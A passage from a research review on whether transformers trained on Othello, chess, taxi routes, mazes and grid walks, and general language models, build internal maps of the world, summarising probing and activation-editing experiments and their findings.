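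To test these descriptions, the researchers silenced the neurons associated with one line. A move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when that line made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different line made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do some of what their rules describe. But the network kept most of its ability to predict legal moves, so it must have other ways of finding them.

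There is also evidence of less local mechanisms. Singh and colleagues note that *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* found circuits that carry changes of ownership from earlier moves to later ones, which their own decision trees would not capture.

The network doesn't always seem to use the full board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a rule such as "play on an empty square surrounded by discs" might be enough. But editing the board in the second half of games still changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the network appears to use both the board and such rules.

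Predictions also become less reliable late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. Its top prediction may still be legal, so this doesn't contradict the much lower error rates Li and colleagues reported.

### When ordinary games hide the errors

A network can also make mostly legal moves because the test games resemble its training games. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work in which Keyon Vafa and others tested an Othello network trained on championship games. The network could allow a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A network trained on synthetic games did not have these problems.

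Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such failures in chess. They trained 24 transformers and made each one play black against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Yet the opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. A single illegal move counted as a failure, so some failures would be expected in long games, but at a legal-move rate of 99.9%, a network making 75 moves would fail in only about 7% of games.

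A network trained on 16 million human games failed in a little under 40% of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. It had learned to continue games like those in its training data, but was much less reliable in positions that people rarely reach. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) includes random legal games in its benchmark to test for this weakness.

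Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether a wrong internal board caused the mistakes. A second opponent chose moves that made a board probe as inaccurate as possible. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it caused an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. Only 14% of the illegal moves it caused would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe. When the network made an illegal move, its activations usually contained enough information to rule that move out.

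Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little or no causal role in most of their networks. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, because they read the board only from the last layer. A network may use a board in its middle layers and leave traces of it in the last layer, where only the final prediction remains to be made. Karvonen's edits show that an internal board can influence a chess network's moves. Balogh and Jelasity's results show that a network with an accurate board may still fail to use it correctly.

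### Can the network use the board for something new?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what networks had learned by giving them new tasks and examining their inductive bias, which is their tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. If a network has learned to represent a game by its board, what it learns about one list of moves should carry over to any other list that produces the same board.

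The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists of moves. They then recorded the labels it predicted for other lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. The first is high if the network predicts the same label for lists that lead to the same board, and the second is high if it does not consistently do so for lists that lead to different boards.

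The table compares networks that first learned to predict Othello moves with networks that learned the labels from scratch. Mamba is a type of network that carries a memory forward through the sequence.

| Network | Same board | Different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, after Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba, from scratch | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, after Othello | 0.682 | 0.728 |

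The trained transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. But training on Othello did not make it better at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and made it worse at distinguishing sequences that lead to different boards. Mamba improved on the first measure but not the second.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards with the same legal moves, much as a network trained on routes might group intersections that allow the same turns. The trained transformer scored 0.458 at separating different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at separating boards with different legal moves. All five types of network they tested scored lower when the legal moves were the same. When they trained a Mamba network to output the full board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

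Two features of the test limit what can be concluded from these scores. To stop networks from succeeding by recognising reordered moves, the researchers used only 210 openings, each ten moves long and all leading to the same final board, so the boards along the way were often similar. A learner that represented every disc correctly might still give similar boards similar answers, which is usually a sensible way to generalise but would lower its score when the labels are random. Boards with the same legal moves may also share more discs, and the comparison does not control for this.

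The same paper also reports results more favourable to the networks. Vafa and colleagues trained them to answer questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer was right 95.6% of the time if it had already been trained to predict Othello moves and 75.4% if it had not. When it had to say whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Knowing the legal moves is not generally enough to answer these questions, so predicting moves must have taught the network more about the board than which moves are legal.

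### A map or a set of responses?

Two philosophical accounts, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), treat Othello-GPT as a network with an internal model of the game. The evidence for local rules does not refute this. The Sokoban circuit also builds its plans from local rules. And a correct board would be just as useful to the network whether it was calculated with one general procedure or many special cases.

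The editing experiments are good evidence that Othello-GPT networks trained on synthetic games have more than a set of responses, which would link patterns of past moves directly to predictions. If they had only responses, we would not expect changing the recorded owner of one disc to produce the right legal moves for the new board. Some late-game predictions may still be closer to responses.

Othello-GPT's internal board is better described as a world model than as a cognitive map. It is accurate in ordinary games, but it was shaped by training that rewarded only its use in predicting moves, and Othello-GPT doesn't use it to reach a goal. Local rules could make the board unreliable in rare positions, because errors that cancel out in common positions may not cancel out there.

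A test could combine the edits with one of Vafa and colleagues' new tasks. Researchers could train a small readout on Othello-GPT's final activations to predict which colour has more discs, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They could then use Nanda and colleagues' method to change the owner of one disc on a board where the count is close. The edit should change both the predicted legal moves and the predicted majority if the network has a general-purpose board, but it could change only the legal moves if the network has separate rules for each purpose.

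A second test could look for fragility by checking whether the probe's errors depend on how often each line of discs appeared in training. If the model relies on a collection of local rules, the error rate should be higher on rare lines than on common ones, even when the rare lines are just as short and simple, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs should give about the same error rate on both.

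## Do transformers trained on routes learn the street map?

A transformer that gives directions must keep track of its position, much as Othello-GPT keeps track of a board, but it must also reach a destination. Researchers can therefore test both how well it represents a layout and whether it uses that representation to choose a route.

### Good directions, strange map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each leading from one intersection to the next. Each training sequence consisted of a token for the origin, one for the destination, compass directions such as "north" or "southwest", and a token that ended the ride. The network learned to predict the next token, and received neither coordinates nor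 the names of the intersections along the way.

The researchers made three sets of rides and trained a separate network on each.

| Training rides | How the researchers made them | Number of rides | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest path between a real pickup and drop-off | 2.9 million | 12 layers, 89 million weights |
| Noisy shortest paths | The same, with random delays on each street to imitate traffic | 31 million | 48 layers, 1.5 billion weights |
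| Random walks | A random start, then 3 to 100 random legal moves | 91 million | 48 layers, 1.5 billion weights |

In a random walk, the destination is simply the place where the walk happens to end.

For origins and destinations that they had not seen paired in training, all three networks produced routes that followed real streets to the destination 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly every predicted move was legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

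Legal moves are weak evidence that a network has learned the map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full. Similarly, a network that has confused two intersections makes no visible mistake if its next move is legal at both.

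They therefore designed two tests that cover longer sequences of moves. The compression test uses two routes of equal length that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The taxi's legal continuations depend only on where it is and where it is going, so the network should accept the same continuations after either route. The researchers sample 30 continuations after the first route, and the pair passes only if the network gives every move in all 30 a probability above 1% after the second.

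The distinction test uses pairs of routes that lead to different situations. For each pair, the researchers list short sequences of moves that are legal in one situation but not the other, then count how many the network accepts only where they are legal.

In a third test, the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with a random legal one, while ensuring the taxi could still reach its destination. Because all the streets stay open, this test resembles the forced actions used to distinguish open-loop from closed-loop control more than it resembles Tolman's blocked paths.

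| Training rides | Compression score | Differences recognised | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk network did best by far, but it still failed the compression test for half the situations. When the researchers replaced 75% of its moves with the legal move it had given the lowest probability, it completed only 51% of its routes.

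Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever a route fitted them and added a new street only when a route required one. The map built from 6,400 trips contained many impossible streets, including some labelled "northwest" that ran east and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers randomly relabelled moves in correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

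This control assumes that the network's errors are isolated and random. A driver with a perfect map who mistakes one corner for another makes a different kind of error, because he chooses a move that would be correct at the other corner.

### A faithful map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the street map in the random-walk network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting direction in activation space serves as the intersection's code. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the code that best matched the current activations. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

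The researchers then edited the network's code for the taxi's position. Suppose the taxi is just south of its destination, so it should go north. From the intersection just west of the destination, it should go east. The researchers subtracted the code for the southern intersection and added the code for the western one. If the network uses its position code, its next move should now be east.

For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections the researchers could test, the edit produced the predicted move in most test scenes. In a sample of 200 scenes, the network made the predicted move 93% of the time with the edit, 8% of the time when they used codes for random intersections, and never without an edit.

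A street map contains the connections between intersections as well as the intersections themselves. For each of the eight compass directions, Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which intersection the taxi would reach if it moved that way. The probes predicted correctly 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

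A second test came closer to a causal intervention. The researchers inserted one intersection's code into otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's code grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets.

The evidence is less consistent for streets than for intersections. In a smaller random-walk network that navigated better, the correct code was among the top five for only 39.7% of streets, compared with about 93% in the larger one. The probes still worked well on the smaller network. Beckmann and colleagues think the insertion test is too artificial for some networks, because it supplies only one past position, while the network normally uses many.

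On a normal ride, the network computes its position largely from its recent positions, rather than recalculating it from the full list of moves at every step. When the researchers erased the position codes from all earlier steps of rides about 30 moves long, the accuracy of the decoded position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept the six most recent codes, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the codes for the earlier moves instead made almost no difference.

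### A compass for the goal

The network also has a separate code for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. It is a plane in the space of activations, where the angle corresponds to the straight-line bearing from the taxi to its goal. They could read the bearing with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing for 12 moves, the taxi travelled in that direction, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

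Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but the taxi reached only 23% of goals 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%. The position code therefore favours legal moves, while the compass favours those that lead towards the goal.

An agent could navigate this way without planning a route, by always taking the legal street that points most directly toward the goal. It would need the map only to track its position and know which moves are legal. None of these experiments found extended paths like those in the Sokoban agents' activations.

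The network can take much more direct routes than it normally does. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in its activations that controls how much it wanders. Pushing the activations along this direction cut the average length of its successful routes from 3.7 to 1.26 times the shortest possible, but also reduced the share of rides that ended at the goal from 95% to 89%. The network normally imitates its training data, like the chess network that played worse than it could after a random opening.

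### How a good map produces bad directions

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to confusion between intersections. The network has 1,600 activations per layer to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the intersections' codes cannot all be at right angles to each other, a condition called superposition. The codes are packed more tightly than they need to be, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's code is 48 degrees from the nearest other code.

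When the codes for two neighbouring positions are 48 degrees apart and one is active, the other's reading is about 0.67 times as high as the active one's. The table shows the effect on a strong and a weak position signal. The weak value is typical of the worst failures.

| Strength of the true position signal | Reading for the neighbouring code | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 335 | 165 |
| 170 | 114 | 56 |

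The network's position code also contains other activity, which changes from step to step and typically adds or subtracts 50 to 90 from a reading. This variation rarely closes a gap of 165 between two readings but can easily close one of 56, and then the wrong intersection has the highest reading.

Most such mix-ups do no harm because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes. The network can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. Grouping situations by their legal moves makes the network more reliable here, although Vafa and others had treated this tendency as a sign of a poor world model.

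The protection fails when the signal becomes so weak that a less similar code can take over, which happens mainly on long rides with distant goals. For the trips used to draw the implied map, the shortest route was typically 32 moves, compared with nine for the training rides. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 left made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the trips used for the map, but accounted for 57% of the trips that ended in an illegal move. The position signal drops sharply in these states, while the other activity increases with the length of the ride.

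Edits to the network's activity support this explanation. When Beckmann and colleagues weakened the position signal and added noise on rides that were going well, the network began to make illegal moves. When they removed the unwanted activity just before an illegal move, the probability of an illegal move fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

### What the compression and detour tests measured

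Forced detours have a similar effect. A single forced move does not noticeably disturb the position code. But the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability usually leads away from the goal, so repeated detours leave the taxi far from its destination late in a long ride.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes using the compression test, which appears to measure whether the network recognises that two routes lead to the same place. They decoded the correct shared intersection from both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. They then kept 60 pairs fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 for the nearest destinations and 0.17 for the farthest.

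The test is harder for distant destinations because the continuations are longer. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 predictions. If each prediction had an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, only about 8% of pairs would pass, even though the network recognised almost every situation correctly.

The score can also overstate how much of the map a network has learned, because two routes can pass the test if the network continues both in the same wrong way. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.40 although fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

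Finally, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the position signal by adding the correct intersection's code after every move. The detours were again the moves to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

| Measure | Original network | With a stronger position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

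This shows that the network can use its map better when it has a clear position. But the edit gives the network the taxi's correct location, and the code for that location also favours the legal moves there, so the edit might reduce illegal moves whatever their cause. More than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed. Some of these failures have another cause, since the network stopped in the wrong place on about a tenth of such rides.

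The two papers also use different standards. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has recovered the world model only if it accepts exactly the legal sequences of moves, and the random-walk network still doesn't. Beckmann and colleagues examine what the network represents and whether it uses that representation. Their edits are good evidence that the network's internal map was largely accurate, and that the strange map arose because the network sometimes tracked its position incorrectly.

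### What shortest paths leave out

The networks trained on shortest paths are a different matter. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where position edits usually work | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
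| Street connections decoded | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with all legal moves identified | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Successful rides with detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path network is much smaller than the random-walk network, so it is fairer to compare the random-walk network with the noisy-shortest-path network, which has the same size and design. The noisy-shortest-path network also trained on more data, about 8.4 billion tokens including repeats, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network, so neither size nor the amount of training can explain why its map is so much worse.

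The kind of route a transformer is trained on probably affects how well it learns the street map. On a shortest path, the network only has to predict the best move, so it gains little from knowing which other streets leave the intersection. On a random walk, any legal move might come next, so good predictions require knowing all of them. Othello networks trained on championship games and on random games showed the same contrast. But the random walks also included three times as many distinct rides and started from everywhere in Manhattan, while the other rides followed real taxi demand. A fair test of the effect of route type would use random walks and shortest paths with the same starting points and the same number of rides.

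A network that predicted shortest paths perfectly would do badly on the distinction test even if it had learned every street, because it would give almost no probability to other legal moves. The training routes explain the detour results less easily. An average shortest-path ride has about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of becoming a detour, about 68% of such rides will have no detours. The network completed 69% of rides at this detour rate, which is what we would expect if a single detour were usually enough to make it fail.

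Vafa and colleagues used a linear probe to read the shortest-path network's position with 91% accuracy. On a shortest path, however, the probe may be decoding only the origin, the destination and the number of moves so far. In a separate experiment on this network, Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe with 92.3% accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions produced the predicted move in only 20.5% of scenes.

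Both shortest-path networks represent roughly where the goal lies, but they seem not to have learned the streets away from their usual routes. Their knowledge resembles one of Tolman's strip-maps. After a detour, such a network may still favour moves towards the goal, but many of those moves will not follow real streets.

Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network trained on random walks and found that it also developed a sense of direction before a detailed map. After 3,000 training steps, its sense of direction was nearly as accurate as it would get, and it identified the full set of legal moves at 98% of intersections. Only 22% of intersections could be reliably told apart at that point, compared with 95% after 30,000 steps. The network seems to have learned what it could do at each kind of intersection before it learned to distinguish them. This was a single training run, so the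 order may differ in other networks.

### Grids with new names

In the taxi experiments, a network can store the layout of Manhattan in its weights. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) instead used 4 × 4 grids and gave the 16 places new two-letter names in every sequence, so the network had to work out the arrangement from the moves and names it had just read, as the blind agents had to do in an unfamiliar house.

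One 12-layer transformer was trained to predict each direction and place in random walks of 120 steps. Another first read a walk that visited every place once, then had to produce the shortest path between two of those places.

The researchers erased the activations of all past direction tokens at the input to a chosen layer to test whether each network still needed them there. The random-walk network had to name the place it returned to after a loop of four to twelve moves. Its accuracy was near zero when they erased the activations at early layers but 100% when they erased them at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the network must have combined the past moves into a position stored elsewhere in its activations. Linear probes also predicted the coordinates best at layer 8, where they explained 93% of the variation.

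The shortest-path network showed no such jump. Its accuracy improved gradually as the researchers erased the direction tokens in later layers, but it depended on those tokens throughout the network. It was perfect on its own task but failed completely when the introductory walk had a different length. On paths straight across a 5 × 5 grid, it was right 3.6% of the time, while the random-walk network made correct next moves 98.3% of the time on grids of that size.

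These results fit the Manhattan findings, but the two networks differed in both training data and objective. The random-walk network was trained to predict every step, which rewarded tracking its position throughout the walk. The shortest-path network received no training signal for predicting the introductory walk. The erasure experiment also used a different task for each network. As with the single-house control, we can't tell which difference mattered.

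Baumgartner and colleagues made a third network by training the shortest-path network further, with random walks as the introduction, while still asking for shortest paths. It did better on new grids, reaching 42% accuracy on 5 × 5 grids, but it still depended just as much on the direction tokens. Random walks alone were therefore not enough to change its method, though a network trained this way from the start might have learned a different one.

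The random-walk network did not always rely on a map. After only two or three steps, it strongly favoured reversing its last move, which is always legal. Its accuracy dropped to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% beyond 30 steps as this bias disappeared. Its last layers also grouped places by their available moves, with corners separate from edges and the centre, much as the Manhattan network's did.

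### Opening a wall inside the network

Nobody has tested whether editing one street in the Manhattan network changes its route, but researchers have done something similar with transformers that solve mazes. These transformers receive a shuffled list of the openings between neighbouring cells, followed by a start and a target, and write out the path.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) used a linear decoder to reconstruct a whole maze from a transformer's activations at a single token. They had little success changing the transformer's path by editing activations along directions like those the decoder used, so they could not show that the transformer used the decoded map.

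Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. In two maze-solving transformers, they found features that each corresponded to one opening. The first layer builds each feature by combining the names of the two cells the opening connects, at the punctuation mark that follows them.

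When the researchers switched on the feature for an opening that wasn't in the maze, the network often changed its path as if the opening were there. Switching off the feature for a real opening was less effective. One transformer had a separate feature for each opening, while the other needed both a specific feature and a general one. This difference may explain why earlier edits along a single direction had failed.

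The second transformer could not solve mazes with more openings than those in its training data. When the researchers added an extra opening to its internal representation of the maze, however, it responded correctly in 35% of cases. It therefore failed on larger mazes at least partly because the input was longer, not because it was unable to use another opening. Like the Manhattan network, it had a more general ability than its behaviour showed.

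These edits show that the networks use individual connections to choose a path, which the taxi evidence does not show. But the maze experiments reveal less about how a network learns a map, because the input lists every opening, whereas a taxi network has to infer the streets from millions of rides. The researchers also edited the features soon after the network had processed the list, so the edit is close to changing the input itself.

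### Encouraging a network to keep a map

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it has little need to summarise its situation as it goes along. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added an objective that creates this need. During training, a small extra network receives the transformer's current final-layer activations and the next token, and must predict the transformer's next activations:

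current activations + next move → next activations

The extra network has no access to earlier parts of the ride, so it can succeed only if the current activations contain everything about the past that matters for what follows. For a taxi ride, this includes at least the current intersection and the destination. Teoh and colleagues prove that a transformer must have such a summary if it perfectly meets both this objective and ordinary next-token prediction, although real training only approximates perfect performance.

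They trained small transformers on the random walks through Manhattan for six passes over the data, whereas Vafa and others had used one. The table compares their method, next-latent prediction, with two standard methods. For the detour column, they replaced 75% of moves with random legal ones.

| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
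| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next activations | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Predicting several tokens ahead helped just as much with detours, so that improvement does not require predicting activations. The advantage also shrank in a harder test, in which Beckmann and colleagues forced the moves to which each network assigned the lowest probability. Next-latent prediction raised the success rate there only from 77.5% to 78.5%, although it clearly improved the network's internal map. The accuracy of the street probes rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, and the network confused intersections less than half as often. Both small networks did better on detours than the large random-walk network, perhaps because they had trained for longer.

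Another option is to build path integration into the network. Standard transformers encode where a token comes in the sequence. In Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, each token instead produces a movement, and the network adds up the movements to get a position. It represents this position as a set of angles:

angle = ω × (sum of the movements so far)

If a step east counts as 1 and a step west as −1, two steps east and one west add up to 1. Multiplying this sum by ω values of 90 and 72 degrees gives angles of 90 and 72 degrees. The first angle repeats every four steps and the second every five, so together they distinguish 20 positions, just as the remainders did in the grid-cell corridor. The network learns the values of ω and the movement for each token.

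Rambaud and colleagues tested this on walks around a grid that alternate moves with randomly placed objects. When the walk returns to an earlier location, the network has to predict the object there, which it can do reliably only by recognising the place. The input does not mark which tokens are moves. A one-layer MapFormer was almost perfect, even on walks twice as long as those in training and on a larger, emptier grid. A four-layer standard transformer scored 82% under the training conditions and 68% on the longer walks. In the trained MapFormer, objects produced almost no movement, while opposite directions produced opposite movements.

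This design suits an open grid, where the same moves lead to the same place in any order. The test also measured only whether the network recognised a place; the network never had to choose a route. In Manhattan, the length of a move north varies by intersection, and some moves are illegal. Adding up compass directions would give only an approximate position, and the network would still have to learn the streets.

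## Do general language models form maps and use them?

The transformers in the last two sections each trained on one kind of sequence, such as Othello games or taxi rides. A general language model trains on a huge range of text. Its weights may store a map of real geography learned in training, or its activations may represent a map of a layout described in the prompt.

### Routes through described places

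Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of eight language models, including GPT-4, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval* (subtitled "No Emergent Planning" in one version). The prompts, modelled on experiments with people, described how a set of places were connected and asked for a route through them. The models invented connections, went round in loops and chose needlessly long routes. To study these failures more closely, Momennejad and colleagues gave GPT-4 layouts of three clusters of places.

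These errors can reflect different weaknesses. A model that invents a connection probably has an inaccurate map, while one that loops or takes an unnecessarily long route may have an accurate map but plan badly with it.

Later tests covered more abilities and newer models. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) tested large-scale mapping, reasoning about shapes, and spatial attention and memory, often using the same task in both text and images. They concluded that spatial cognition had not yet emerged in these models.

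*Theory of Space* (2026) had models explore simulated environments and write out a map as they went. GPT-5.2's maps were noticeably better when it explored through text than through images, so some of its errors in the visual version may come from misreading the images. GPT-5.2 often turned until it found a doorway and then headed for it, while other models more often repeated checks. Looking for doorways is a sensible way to explore, but like the Bug algorithm, it doesn't require a map. The written map is also separate from the model's moves, so a model could write an accurate map without using it to choose where to go.

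### Real places stored in the weights

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in the Llama 2 models. They recorded the models' activations at the names of real places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off about halfway through the network.

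A model could learn these coordinates from text that contains no coordinates. Texts often mention neighbouring towns together, or with the same rivers and regions, so learning to predict words could give the towns' names similar activations.

This knowledge is of limited use for navigation because coordinates give the direction from one city to another but not the roads between them, just as a grid-cell code leaves out walls. The probes also don't show whether the model uses the coordinates. Researchers could test this by editing a city's coordinates in the activations, then asking the model which of two other cities is closer to that city.

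### Relations read from a prompt

A model can't rely on geography it learned in training when a prompt describes an invented layout. Researchers have found directions in a language model's activations that encode the positions of objects described in text, and have changed the model's predictions by editing the activations along those directions.

Language models' spatial codes may be limited to particular tasks. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) used several kinds of spatial problem. Its linear probes explained at most about 40% of the variation in the quantities they were trained to predict. Copying activations from one problem to another reliably shifted the model's answers, so the model did use the information. But the codes were fragile, and those for relations, orientation and coordinates had little in common.

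In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) give the most detailed account of how models store relations. They tested 11 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on family trees, orderings by age and similar problems, but not on routes. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a third that followed from them. Models with more than about 10 billion weights usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

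To find out how the models did this, the researchers combined activations from different prompts. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a prompt in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The models then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The activations therefore carried Eve's name and the role of middle generation, but not the fact that Daisy was her mother. As a formula:

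activations for a person ≈ name + role

If this is right, the difference between two roles should be the same for every name. Qin and colleagues measured the difference using one name, then added it to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's. The models answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

A further experiment tested whether the models compute a position for each person as they process a prompt. In the original prompt, Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In a second prompt, Alice has mother Beth, and Beth has daughter Carol, which makes Carol Alice's sister. The words "has daughter Carol" appear in both, so the researchers copied the activations for those words from the second prompt into the first. If the models had already computed Carol's position relative to Alice, the copied activations should make them treat her as a sister. If they had stored only the link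 between Beth and Carol, they should still treat her as a granddaughter.

The models' answers mostly suggest that they store separate links and join them when a question requires it, as a planner does with its transitions. Some answers, especially about family trees, shifted towards what we would expect if the models worked out each position while reading, which would be more like path integration.

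The links can be inconsistent with each other. By editing a few stored items, the researchers made models answer that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy, which cannot both fit in a single family tree. The models seem to look up a relation and its reverse in separate entries, which usually agree because they come from the same sentence.

These problems required joining only two links. A route between opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid has eight links, and a model has a fixed number of layers in which to join them before it produces its next token.

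### A layout the model does not use

Qin and colleagues stated every link explicitly in their prompts. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) made models infer the links instead. They assigned an unrelated word to each cell of a grid and gave the models a long random walk through the grid, written as a list of words. Only the order of the words showed which cells were neighbours.

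The first tests covered four open-weight models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2. As the walk went on, the activations for words in neighbouring cells generally became more alike, and the distances between activations came to match the distances on the grid. The models had never trained on these grids, so they formed the layout from the prompt alone.

The models could usually continue the walk with a word from a neighbouring cell when the walk was the start of their own reply. They struggled to name the next word when the walk was in the user's message, even though their activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases. The successes are weak evidence that the models used a map, because a model can continue a walk just by finding an earlier appearance of the current word and copying the word that followed, which is a response to a cue.

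Lepori and colleagues therefore designed a task that copying can't solve. One column of the grid might read "city", "lamp", "wing", "rope" from top to bottom. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule such as "two steps down", which pairs "city" with "wing". The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. The walk never goes directly from "city" to "wing", so the model has to use the layout.

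On 4 × 4 grids, the open-weight models were right about 40% of the time on both the two-step rule and a one-step version. This is not much better than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time on either rule. For the one-step rule, the guess would be a random neighbour. For the two-step rule, it would be one of the three words left over, because the six examples and the question use 13 of the 16.

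Some models scored over 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The layout was also less clear in the models' activations while they processed the examples than during the walk, as if they had not carried it over to the new task. Longer walks and examples of the completed task did not help.

The researchers then tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did much better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. A lack of information can't explain this, because a 5 × 5 grid has 40 links and a walk of 1,500 steps crosses each about 37 times on average. The comparison between lines and grids isn't quite fair, though, because the prompts for lines listed pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk.

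The Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt spelled out the grid. When they had to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. Their main weakness therefore seems to be turning a walk into a usable layout, rather than applying a rule to a known one.

### What one task leaves out

*Latent learning* offers an explanation for a related failure, in which a network can't use what it learned in training for a new purpose. Training adjusts the weights to improve performance on the current task, but nothing makes the network store what it learns in a form that would suit another task, even if it has learned all the facts that task requires. The paper's title refers to the rats that learned about a maze before they had any reason to.

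A simple case is a network that has trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". The table shows the pattern that the account predicts.

| Question | Sentence also in the prompt? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | No | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Yes | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | No | Usually wrong |

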